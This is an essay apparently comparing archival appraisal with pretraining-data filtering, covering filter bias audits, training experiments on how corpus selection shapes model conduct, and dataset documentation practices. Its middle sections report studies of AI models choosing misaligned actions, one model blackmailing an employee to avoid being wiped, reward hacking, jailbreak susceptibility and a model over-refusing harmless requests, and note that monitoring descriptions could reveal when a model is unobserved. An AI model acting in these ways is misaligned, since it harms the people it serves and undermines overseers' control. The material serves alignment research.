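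Some expected biases were small or did not appear. Pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organizations, although organizations can afford editors. A country's wealth had no significant relationship to its sites' scores, and the relationship with an occupation's prestige was small.

Language filters produced a clearer geographical pattern. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove English-language sites from eastern Asia as those from northern Europe. Some of these pages also contained a second language, and others had names of people and places that the software mistook for another language. Asian sites still had the lowest language scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

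The loss of the Asian sites is a stronger reason to change a filter than the loss of a home inspector's advertising, which few archivists would have kept. No developer would defend removing an English page because it mentions too many people from Taipei.

### Filters now in use

Developers have largely moved from word lists to classifiers, and the newer classifiers give higher scores for style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers that Nvidia made for its Nemotron-CC corpus. The average score rose under all three, from 1.19 to 1.49 for FineWeb-Edu's. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of the pages passed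 the threshold of 3 only after the rewrite.

Some of that increase may be deserved, since a well-organized page is easier to learn from. But the large model that supplied the original grades also seems to have graded too high. On 100 pages chosen for their large changes in score, human graders gave an average of 0.77 points less than the model did. Writers who already know how to sound like an encyclopedia have an advantage under these classifiers, although the experiment did not test whether such writers belong to particular groups.

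In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on web pages labeled African American English or white mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to the African American English pages. The researchers also found that these pages made up about 0.03 percent of FineWeb but only 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu, which consists of the FineWeb pages that pass the educational classifier. The filter seems to have cut their share about thirtyfold.

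The labels are a serious problem, however. They come from the same tweet-trained software that Dodge and colleagues used. Deas and colleagues had native speakers check its labels on C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the pages to which the software gave a probability between 50 and 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those to which it gave at least 90 percent. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 16-filter test used pages above 80 percent, so the filters may partly have been rejecting keyword spam, as they should. The same doubt applies to the 42 percent removal rate from 2021.

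Other evidence from the same audit is somewhat firmer. Separate software looked for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and filtering with C4's word list made every one less frequent. Deas and colleagues also ran the 16 filters on transcripts of real conversations, and 11 of them scored the transcripts higher than tweets and song lyrics. But without matching transcripts of white speakers, this doesn't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

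Whether filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men depends on the type of filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on Common Crawl text that named people with Wikidata entries. C4's word list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. Among the Western women removed by this list, another word list and three toxicity classifiers combined, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A quality classifier trained on OpenWebText removed mentions of the men more often (45 percent) than mentions of the women (33 percent).

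Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize the first result, because the word list is meant to reduce harm and the quality classifier isn't. But many pipelines use both kinds of filter, and the quality classifier removes far more text. If the two act independently, applying both would raise women's share of the Western names from about 21 percent to about 24 percent. The quality classifier was also a poor safety filter. It removed 45 percent of all the sentences but only 31 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

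*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by some of the same researchers, reports how often C4's word list flagged sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people, 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people, and 99 percent of those mentioning Central Americans. These percentages are less alarming than they look because they leave out every sentence that no filter flagged. If the filters flag one in a hundred sentences about a group, and the list accounts for 77 percent of those, then the list removes fewer than one in a hundred sentences about that group. The old word list caused most of the excess flagging, while two classifiers flagged 8 percent and 0.4 percent of the same Central American sentences.

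Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the audit and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the filters are wrong.

The evidence on how filters treat languages other than English is mixed. *Fanar* (2025), which describes a group of Arabic-centered models, shows a good Arabic article that failed one of C4's rules, and its developers built their own filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language identification is unreliable for many smaller languages and dialects, so a pipeline can discard text in them before anyone judges its quality. But *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that classifiers derived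 from English ones did as well as classifiers built for the languages themselves, without favoring English-centered content. However, the scores shifted in languages outside the training set, so a single threshold could filter some languages much more strictly than others.

So current classifiers still favor certain topics and a formal style, and language filters still put some regions at a disadvantage. The evidence that they remove particular groups' writing is weaker than it is for the 2019 word list. None of the audits from 2025 and 2026 uses writers' descriptions of themselves, as Lucy and colleagues did, to test an educational classifier. That would be the most useful next test, but outsiders can run it only on public filters, and most leading companies do not publish theirs.

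### Better scores

Developers can reply that filtering works. A corpus that represented the web faithfully would be largely spam. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, found that models trained on filtered Romanian text did better on several benchmarks, and speakers of a language with few good corpora have good reason to want that improvement.

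But a filter can raise scores while discarding text for bad reasons. In one experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the reference documents were shorter than the ordinary ones, and the classifier learned to use length as a sign of quality. The bias disappeared when the researchers used ordinary documents of similar length. They concluded that such filters help mainly by removing the worst text, not because what remains resembles the reference set. If so, a developer may be able to relax the rules for an underrepresented kind of writing without losing much of the benefit.

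Benchmarks are also a biased measure of what the filters discard. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which contain little African American English. A developer who filters out most of that dialect will see no loss on such a test. Schellenberg's appraisers had a similar problem when they judged records by the needs of the researchers they already knew.

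### When absence is a choice

Some people do not want to be in the archive, which archivists who worry about silence can easily overlook. Kieran Hegarty, writing in 2022 about national web archives, warned against treating every silence as a gap to fill, because absence can reflect "people expressing agency" over where their words appear. Lucy and colleagues likewise note that some authors would prefer to stay out of training data. The gay and lesbian believers who declined to record oral histories because they feared the consequences had also chosen to be absent.

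Website owners can state a similar choice in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they do not want. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's obeys it. Since 2023 many publishers, including the *New York Times*, have used it to refuse crawlers that gather text for AI. A few such refusals can change a corpus noticeably. In OpenWebText, for example, ten websites, nearly all run by news organizations, supply more than a tenth of the documents.

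The file is a crude way to express consent. The owner of a site decides for everyone who writes there, so forum members have no say in whether their posts are included. Refusing Common Crawl also shuts out the linguists and historians who use its copies. A refusal applies only to future visits. Developers have copied the April 2019 crawl behind C4 many times, and a site in that crawl will remain in those copies even if it refuses now.

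Refusals may also make a corpus less representative in ways a filter audit would not detect. Newspapers with lawyers have a reason to refuse, while companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products have a reason to stay in the corpus. A developer could pay the newspapers for a license but is unlikely to negotiate with thousands of small sites.

None of this excuses a filter that removes a group's writing by accident. The group's members have not refused anything, and most will never know their writing was removed. Consent also complicates the obvious remedy of collecting more of their writing. Deas and colleagues warn that doing this without the community's involvement could expose private information and spread caricatures. Their annotators thought that 51 percent of the C4 pages with features of African American English were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements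 in which companies imitated the dialect. Deas and colleagues also cite a finding that African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so a developer might want a model to understand the dialect without imitating it.

### From missing text to a model's behavior

Counting the text a filter removes does not by itself show that the removal harmed anyone. None of these audits surveyed the people whose pages were removed to find out whether they minded. Several measured text about a group instead of text by it, and more text about a group is not always better for its members. For example, removing pornography reduces how often a corpus mentions women, but few women would say that this silences them.

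Small shares can also mislead. Without its word list, C4 would have had 0.11 percent of its pages labeled African American English instead of 0.07 percent. Most of the shortage arose earlier, from who writes online and what the crawler saves. Still, the 0.12 percent of Dolma, another public corpus, that carries this label amounts to 3.1 million documents, and a model might learn a good deal from them if the label is accurate.

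Dodge and colleagues tried to connect a corpus with a model's answers. They took a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4 and asked it 294,000 questions that forced it to choose between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women, one from each group, was a bad driver. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for favorable descriptions and "Arab" for unfavorable ones. In C4, 73 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 66 percent near "Arab".

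That match is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. The model had further training after C4, which could also have produced the bias. Testing whether a filter is responsible requires training one model with the disputed text and another without it, then asking both the same questions.

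## What training experiments show about selection and conduct

Few researchers have run this kind of comparison from the start of pretraining, because even a small model costs tens of thousands of dollars to train. The experiments cover four things a developer can do with a kind of text: remove it, label it, keep it as it is, or write more of it. These roughly correspond to an archivist destroying a record, describing it with a warning, keeping it without comment, or arranging for someone to create one.

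### What a model learns from reading about AI

Novels, films and safety research describe many AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model trained on enough of this text might learn to predict bad behavior from AI assistants, and then behave badly itself when someone tells it that it is one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment and reports the first controlled test of it.

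The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed any document that named an AI company, used a technical term such as "large language model", mentioned a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating some of what remained.

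The third and fourth models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories written by other models. In these documents, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. It takes the misaligned action in the third model's set and the aligned action in the fourth's. Both sets include an explanation of why the system avoided the alternative.

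The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the model applies what it learned to new situations.

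The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It includes four extra models that were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens of training after midtraining.

| Training text | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
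| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misalignment text at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Alignment text in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Alignment text at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

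Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Before post-training, the alignment text lowered the rate on article questions by 36 points, while the filter lowered it by 14.

The unfiltered model's 45 percent is a slightly awkward baseline, though, because it is close to chance. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented every pair in both orders. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so some of the drop to 31 percent may mean only that the filtered model answered less haphazardly. The rise to 51 percent is similarly weak evidence that misalignment text does harm. The models that were given such text late in training provide stronger evidence, since guessing cannot explain a rate of 67 or 74 percent.

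All the models then received the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The filter's advantage on article questions shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but the alignment text kept most of its advantage. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on that text throughout chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

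Filtering and adding alignment text slightly reduced the models' ability. Across seven standard tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49 percent, the filtered one 48, and the one with alignment text throughout training 45. This last model dropped most on grade-school science questions (from 85 to 74 percent) and physical common sense (from 66 to 55). Adding the text late in training lowered the average by only about 2 points. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

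Other training can produce similar scores. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute trained on about ten times as much text with none of these synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action on 15 percent of the article questions after its own post-training. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a developer with a large budget might gain less from alignment text than the table suggests.

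A more basic limit of two-choice questions is that the right answer is obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when prompted to behave well, and 99 percent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A model can therefore do well just by recognizing the approved answer. Its choice doesn't show what it would do halfway through a long task, when nobody has set out the options.

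A further experiment suggests that the lesson is fairly shallow. Other researchers had already found that training a model on narrowly harmful examples can make it broadly misaligned, which they called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining selections consistently protected against it.

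### Removing text

The National Archives destroys some records because confidential information cannot leak from a file that no longer exists. The same reasoning applies to dangerous technical knowledge in a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining text of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They concluded that filtering makes a model's safeguards resistant to tampering. A user can train away a model's refusals to answer dangerous questions, but if the model never learned the answers, the user has to find the material and teach it.

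Removing material from the training data does not stop a user from pasting it into a conversation, where the model can read it. Removal is therefore a much weaker defense against people who already have the information than against people who lack it.

Bad conduct is harder to remove than a set of facts, because it seldom comes from a few identifiable documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training document contributed to a small model's toxic language. Removing the tenth of documents that contributed most reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent, but also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

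The document was the wrong unit of selection because many high-scoring documents were harmless apart from a few words, and others scored highly only because they shared common words with toxic text. When Coalson and colleagues instead discouraged the model from learning particular clusters of tokens, about 2 percent of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 and the model remained about as fluent. An archivist would call this redaction, which takes more work than destroying a file but preserves the rest of its contents.

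Matlin and colleagues conclude more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture are separate experiments. A developer who learns that a document contributed to bad behavior still doesn't know whether deleting it will help.

Tice and colleagues' blocklist shows how much unintended material a crude filter can remove. They designed it to catch all 230 of their labeled examples of hostile machines and other intelligent non-humans, and accepted many false alarms to do so. It removed a news report about a public meeting on military AI ethics and a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest speculates about "genocidal conflict" between humans and a rival species. Tice and colleagues say a blocklist like this is probably unsuitable for a commercial model.

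The filtered model may also have learned too little about AI to have a settled view of how an AI system should act. On a personality test, it scored closer to chance than the unfiltered model did, which in this case meant scoring worse on traits such as manipulativeness. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said the team did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. The researcher worried that filtered models would reason much worse about AI, and so be less useful for alignment research and for advising policymakers on the risks.

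Archivists can restrict access to a record instead of destroying it. They may close a file to the public for fifty years and still let a court see it. Anthropic studied a similar approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The method confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules within a model, which a developer can switch on or off. A vaccine laboratory could then use a version that the general public could not. But anyone who steals the complete model also gets the knowledge, so the approach in *Deep Ignorance* offers better protection for weights that a developer plans to release.

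### Labelling text

An archivist's note on a hateful record works because readers see it, but a label in pretraining data has to change what the model learns. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues added control markers to the training text to show which passages people would prefer and which they would not. The model learned both kinds of writing and which marker went with each, so a developer could ask for the preferred kind by supplying its marker.

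To make a model called SafeLM, Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered web text, rewrote unsafe documents as safer narratives, added examples of refusals and moral education, and labeled harmful passages with a marker. Because they combined these changes, SafeLM's overall results can't show how much the labels contributed.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closest to testing the archivist's note. They used SafeLM's classifier to score about 500 million documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Documents that scored 3 or more made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. Instead of removing these documents, they had another model insert a short comment into each one, averaging 53 tokens. The model wrote in the first person, as if it were an assistant reading along, and judged the preceding passage against a written list of values that the researchers called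 a constitution. They added comments to an equal amount of harmless text too, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful material.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on the same 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the plain text, and another was trained with the comments throughout. In the filtered version, the harmful documents stayed in place, but the model was not trained to predict them. All the models then received the same post-training.

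The model with comments throughout followed the constitution more faithfully than the plain and filtered models. It also did better on moral dilemmas that the comments did not cover. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The model with comments chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the plain model. It was also harder to jailbreak, or trick into helping with something harmful.

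In variations tried on smaller models, comments in the third person, which is how archivists normally write, left the model about as likely to follow the constitution as plain text did. So did neutral summaries. Comments worked in this experiment when they showed somebody responding to the text, but the model lost most of the benefit when it learned from the comments and not from the documents around them.

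The comments improved the model's choices in the dilemmas only when the post-training examples used the same reflective style. After further training on chemistry lessons, all the models became much easier to jailbreak, with one kind of attack succeeding 20 to 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. Mixing in a few thousand of the original safety examples restored their resistance.

SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller models in this comparison, but it also refused 33.2 percent of harmless requests, roughly twice their rate. When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM's underlying model their own post-training, it refused only 17.3 percent of harmless requests, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. A model can score well on jailbreak resistance partly because it refuses too much.

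### Keeping harmful text

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model exposed to some unlabeled toxic text was easier to correct afterward, which is a reason to keep some of that text. A model trained on plenty of abuse can form a clear internal distinction between abuse and ordinary speech. Later training can use that distinction to steer the model away from abuse, and is less effective if the model never learned it.

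Of the four main models Tice and colleagues tested, the one trained on misalignment text throughout had the highest misalignment rate before post-training, at 51 percent. After post-training, its rate was 27 percent, surprisingly lower than the unfiltered model's 35 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned what misaligned AI looks like well enough for post-training to suppress that behavior more precisely.

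They offer this tentatively, and their own results don't entirely fit it. The models that read misalignment text only in midtraining or at the very end finished at 45 and 46 percent, well above the unfiltered model, perhaps because the distinction takes a long time to form. But nobody has explained why the model that had read the text throughout began to improve in the first few billion tokens of midtraining, while it was still reading misalignment documents and before post-training had started.

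In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' alignment text, and another on the same amount of misalignment text. Both copies did better on several tests of chat behavior than a third trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the misalignment text helped more. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good conduct faster later.

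These findings partly support the archival principle that keeping a document does not mean endorsing it. A model can learn from a description of deception without becoming deceptive, provided that later training teaches it which conduct is wanted. That training could fail, or somebody could undo it. Adding misalignment text on purpose would not be safe on this evidence, but developers have less reason to find and remove every story about a robot that kills people.

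### Adding text

Anthropic has gone furthest in writing new text for this purpose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a test in which Claude, reading a company's email, learns that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe Claude. Some versions of Claude threatened to expose the affair. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the safety training, mostly ordinary chats, did not cover such situations, and that the model therefore relied on what it had learned about AI from science fiction.

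Researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent.

Training directly on situations like the test was less useful. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over blackmail and two similar tests. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on cases like the test did not improve results in broader audits. Models trained on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma did about as well on the test with far less training text, and did better in the audits.

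*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different specification of how it should behave, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The resulting models had different values. Documents can therefore influence how a model generalizes from fine-tuning examples that support more than one interpretation.

The evidence on stories is mixed. Tice and colleagues tried about 880 million tokens of classic fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a friendly AI. These stories worked much less well than their documents about specific dilemmas. They suspect that most of each story was plot and scenery, or that models the size of theirs couldn't apply a lesson from a novel to a question about deceiving auditors. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models, and their stories narrated the characters' reasons.

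In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effects of training easier to isolate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on fewer than 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI assistants with this value. The model scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content.

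That comparison favors the documents, which supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens, while the answers supplied only about 0.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test. The advantage disappeared after instruction training on 5,000 unrelated examples, although elsewhere the paper describes the effect as surviving such training.

The documents also illustrate the archival objection to made-to-order records. They imitated institutional reports in which concern for animals consistently led to more efficiency and innovation. Such concern sometimes does have these effects, but a model that learns this as a general fact acquires a false belief along with a kind disposition.

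### Failures and partial replications

OpenAI's experiment was the most direct attempt to repeat Tice and colleagues' result on a more capable model. On the original two-choice questions, the alignment text improved scores and the misalignment text lowered them, though both effects were smaller than in the original experiment. The difference mostly faded as the researchers trained the models to reason through math and coding problems. All three copies had about the same average scores in tests where they acted as agents, such as impossible programming tasks that test whether they cheat.

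This seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who found that their improvements persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. But they rewarded harmless behavior during that stage, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. The two teams also used different documents. So the effects of added text may last when later training supports them and fade when later training is about something else.

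Later training in the opposite direction can be much more destructive. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crews that have had the least. Another described dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the policies led to different choices.

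A model with 110 billion parameters that was trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed so that the dispatcher clearly preferred the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time. It had been trained on more than 2,000 times as many tokens about the charter as those examples contained. In conversation, its answers still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

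Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate. They fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI applying them. This is a serious weakness, because developers want added text to cover situations they cannot demonstrate. But the setting is artificial, and the researchers ran most experiments only once.

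*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a related failure with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training task to earn the reward without doing the work. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways. The researchers trained a model on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct, hoping that it would then hack without drawing conclusions about its character. The model accepted this claim and even defended it in debate, but the misalignment still spread to other behavior. Putting a similar message in the instructions during the training itself worked.

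Many researchers save money by training a finished assistant on new documents instead of repeating its post-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that this makes the assistant's preferences less coherent and weakens its grasp of what is real, so some of the damage in earlier experiments may have come from this shortcut. To avoid the problem, the paper trains the base model on the documents, then transfers the resulting change to the finished assistant.

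There is less agreement on whether text should be added early or late. In the table above, alignment text added only at the very end did nearly as well after post-training as alignment text added throughout. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only in midtraining protected against jailbreaks but did not improve choices in moral dilemmas. Their comparison is cleaner because their early and late models trained on exactly the same text, while Tice and colleagues' late models trained on only about a tenth as much synthetic text as the others.

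In all these experiments, training on one value can affect others unpredictably. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on individual values and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would promote the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer who writes documents about honesty cannot tell from the definition of honesty which other values the model will pick up.

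Good conduct can also fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. But in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training. Because this was post-training, it is not evidence for choosing pretraining text differently.

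### When exclusion is justified

The results support excluding text that contains specific dangerous information few users need, such as a method for making a pathogen more infectious. The model can recognize and decline a request for such a method without knowing the steps. The exclusion still works after someone removes the model's refusals, which matters most for models that anyone can download.

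The case for filtering is much weaker for text that depicts bad conduct. Filtering such text helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but adding good examples helped more, and combining the two made little difference after post-training. A developer who deletes a tenth of a corpus to remove fiction about robots loses a lot of useful text for a small gain.

Descriptions of how developers monitor their models are about conduct, but a model could also use them to work out when it is not being monitored. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering out these descriptions may be worthwhile, although they did not test this.

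The abusive immigration forum mostly raises a question of conduct, so removing it may not be the cautious choice. A developer who trains small models with and without the forum could train a third on a version with a first-person comment added to each thread. But when Minder and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, their comments improved its choices in moral dilemmas by only about 2 points, compared with 18 for the larger model. A developer who had tested only the small model would probably have concluded that the comments were not worth adding.

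## What data cards and open corpora record

Other developers can repeat these experiments only if the researchers recorded what they included in each corpus and what they left out. Anyone who wants to know why an existing model was trained on one kind of text and not another needs the same information. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing a dataset, and a few groups have published entire pretraining corpora.

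### Three forms

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement in 2018 for language datasets. It begins with a "curation rationale", in which the makers explain which texts they included and what they were trying to achieve. Most of the rest records who spoke or wrote the text, in which variety of the language and in what situation, and who annotated it.

The datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, documents a dataset from its conception through its maintenance. In it, a dataset's creators state why they built it and on whose behalf. They also say whether it is a sample of something larger, how they sampled and cleaned the data, and whether they kept the raw version.

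Google researchers published a third form, the Data Card, in 2022, although people also use "data card" loosely for any document of this kind. Google's template has separate headings for inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria, and the next planned update.

An archivist's appraisal report overlaps with these forms only in part.

| What an archivist would explain | Data statement | Datasheet | Google's Data Card |
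|---|---|---|---|
| Why this material was worth keeping | Yes | Partly, under purpose and sampling | Yes |
| What was excluded, and why | Only if the makers volunteer it | Partly, under sampling and cleaning | Criteria for exclusion |
| What the excluded material contained | No | No, but there is a question about raw data | No |
| Which alternatives the appraiser rejected | No | No | No |
| Who made each decision | No | Names the creators, not who decided what | Names the authors and owners |
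| When somebody will reconsider the decision | No | Plans for updates | Next planned update |

A developer who considered the abusive immigration forum and rejected it could answer every question on a datasheet truthfully without mentioning the forum, because the questions are about the finished dataset. The archivists who appraised the FBI's files, by contrast, wrote a profile of every classification, including those they recommended destroying.

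A developer who adds last year's web pages and runs them through the old filter has updated the corpus without reappraising it. In data curation, a field that grew out of library and archival work, when material enters the collection, curators set a schedule for reappraising it.

Jo and Gebru listed datasheets as machine learning's counterpart to archival appraisal records. They noted that archives document how they collected material as well as what it contains. They advised developers to record everything they add to a dataset or select out of it, which a datasheet only partly does.

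*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes datasheets as mainly for people who make and use datasets, but possibly also useful to policy makers and people whose data is included. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) says that such documents can give people in a dataset a means of recourse. Neither list of beneficiaries includes people whose writing a filter removed.

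### How people fill them in

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, drew up a scoring sheet from the principles of data curation and tried it on 25 datasets published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Six had no datasheet or similar document. The makers of some of the other 19 had modified the form they used, leaving out essential details about curation.

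The same team's follow-up, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), brought the total to 60 datasets. The final scoring sheet had 18 criteria on matters such as the dataset's purpose, how its makers collected and processed the data, ethics, and how easily others could find and reuse it. For each criterion, a reviewer first decided whether the documentation met a minimum standard. If it did, the reviewer gave full, partial or no credit for a standard of excellence. Reviewing each dataset took about an hour.

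The main results come from the last 30 datasets, ten each from 2021, 2022 and 2023. Two reviewers scored each one and then discussed their disagreements. The best-documented dataset met 86 percent of the minimum standards and the worst met 39 percent. All 30 had a documented purpose, but none had an estimate of the environmental impact of making the dataset or a discussion of how its makers' own background had shaped it. The last finding is less damning than it sounds, because a paper failed that standard unless it included a dedicated statement on the subject.

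The median dataset met 78 percent of the minimum standards in 2021 but 61 percent in 2023, even though the conference had made its requirements stricter. The share of datasets with a datasheet or similar form fell from 80 to 50 percent. Ten datasets a year are too few to establish a decline, but the new rules had no obvious benefit.

The finding most relevant to selection is that researchers often write up their plan for a dataset after they have built it, when they remember what they decided better than why. Bhardwaj and colleagues quote an earlier study by Muller and others: "Measurement plans tend to record conclusions, not rationales." Canadian archivists had to write down a hypothesis before looking at the records, which made it harder to forget what the alternatives were.

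Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, covered far more datasets but examined each one less closely. They looked at all 24,065 datasets uploaded by March 2023 to Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing datasets and models. Only 30.9 percent had a card with any text, but those datasets accounted for 95 percent of downloads. They then used software to check which cards had text in all five sections of the site's template. Of the 100 most downloaded cards, 86 did, compared with 7.9 percent of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

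This method can show that a section contains text, but not that the text is informative. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1 percent of the text. The template also has a field called "Curation Rationale", which Yang and colleagues describe as the motivation for creating the dataset. A dataset's maker could fill it in without mentioning anything they left out. Later that year, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) drew on the 10,000 most downloaded datasets and found that most of the cards it collected were incomplete.

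*CroissantMiner* (2026) examined 602 papers that introduced datasets and checked each for 30 items from Croissant, a format that lets software read a dataset's description. The average paper supplied 19.2 items. Nearly all papers gave the dataset's name and creators, and more than 90 percent discussed its limitations. But fewer than a quarter described missing data, the item closest to an account of exclusions, and fewer than a quarter gave the collection dates.

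Researchers now seem willing to admit that a dataset has limitations, but less willing to say what is missing from it. A general statement such as "The data may contain biases" would be enough to acknowledge limitations in almost any paper.

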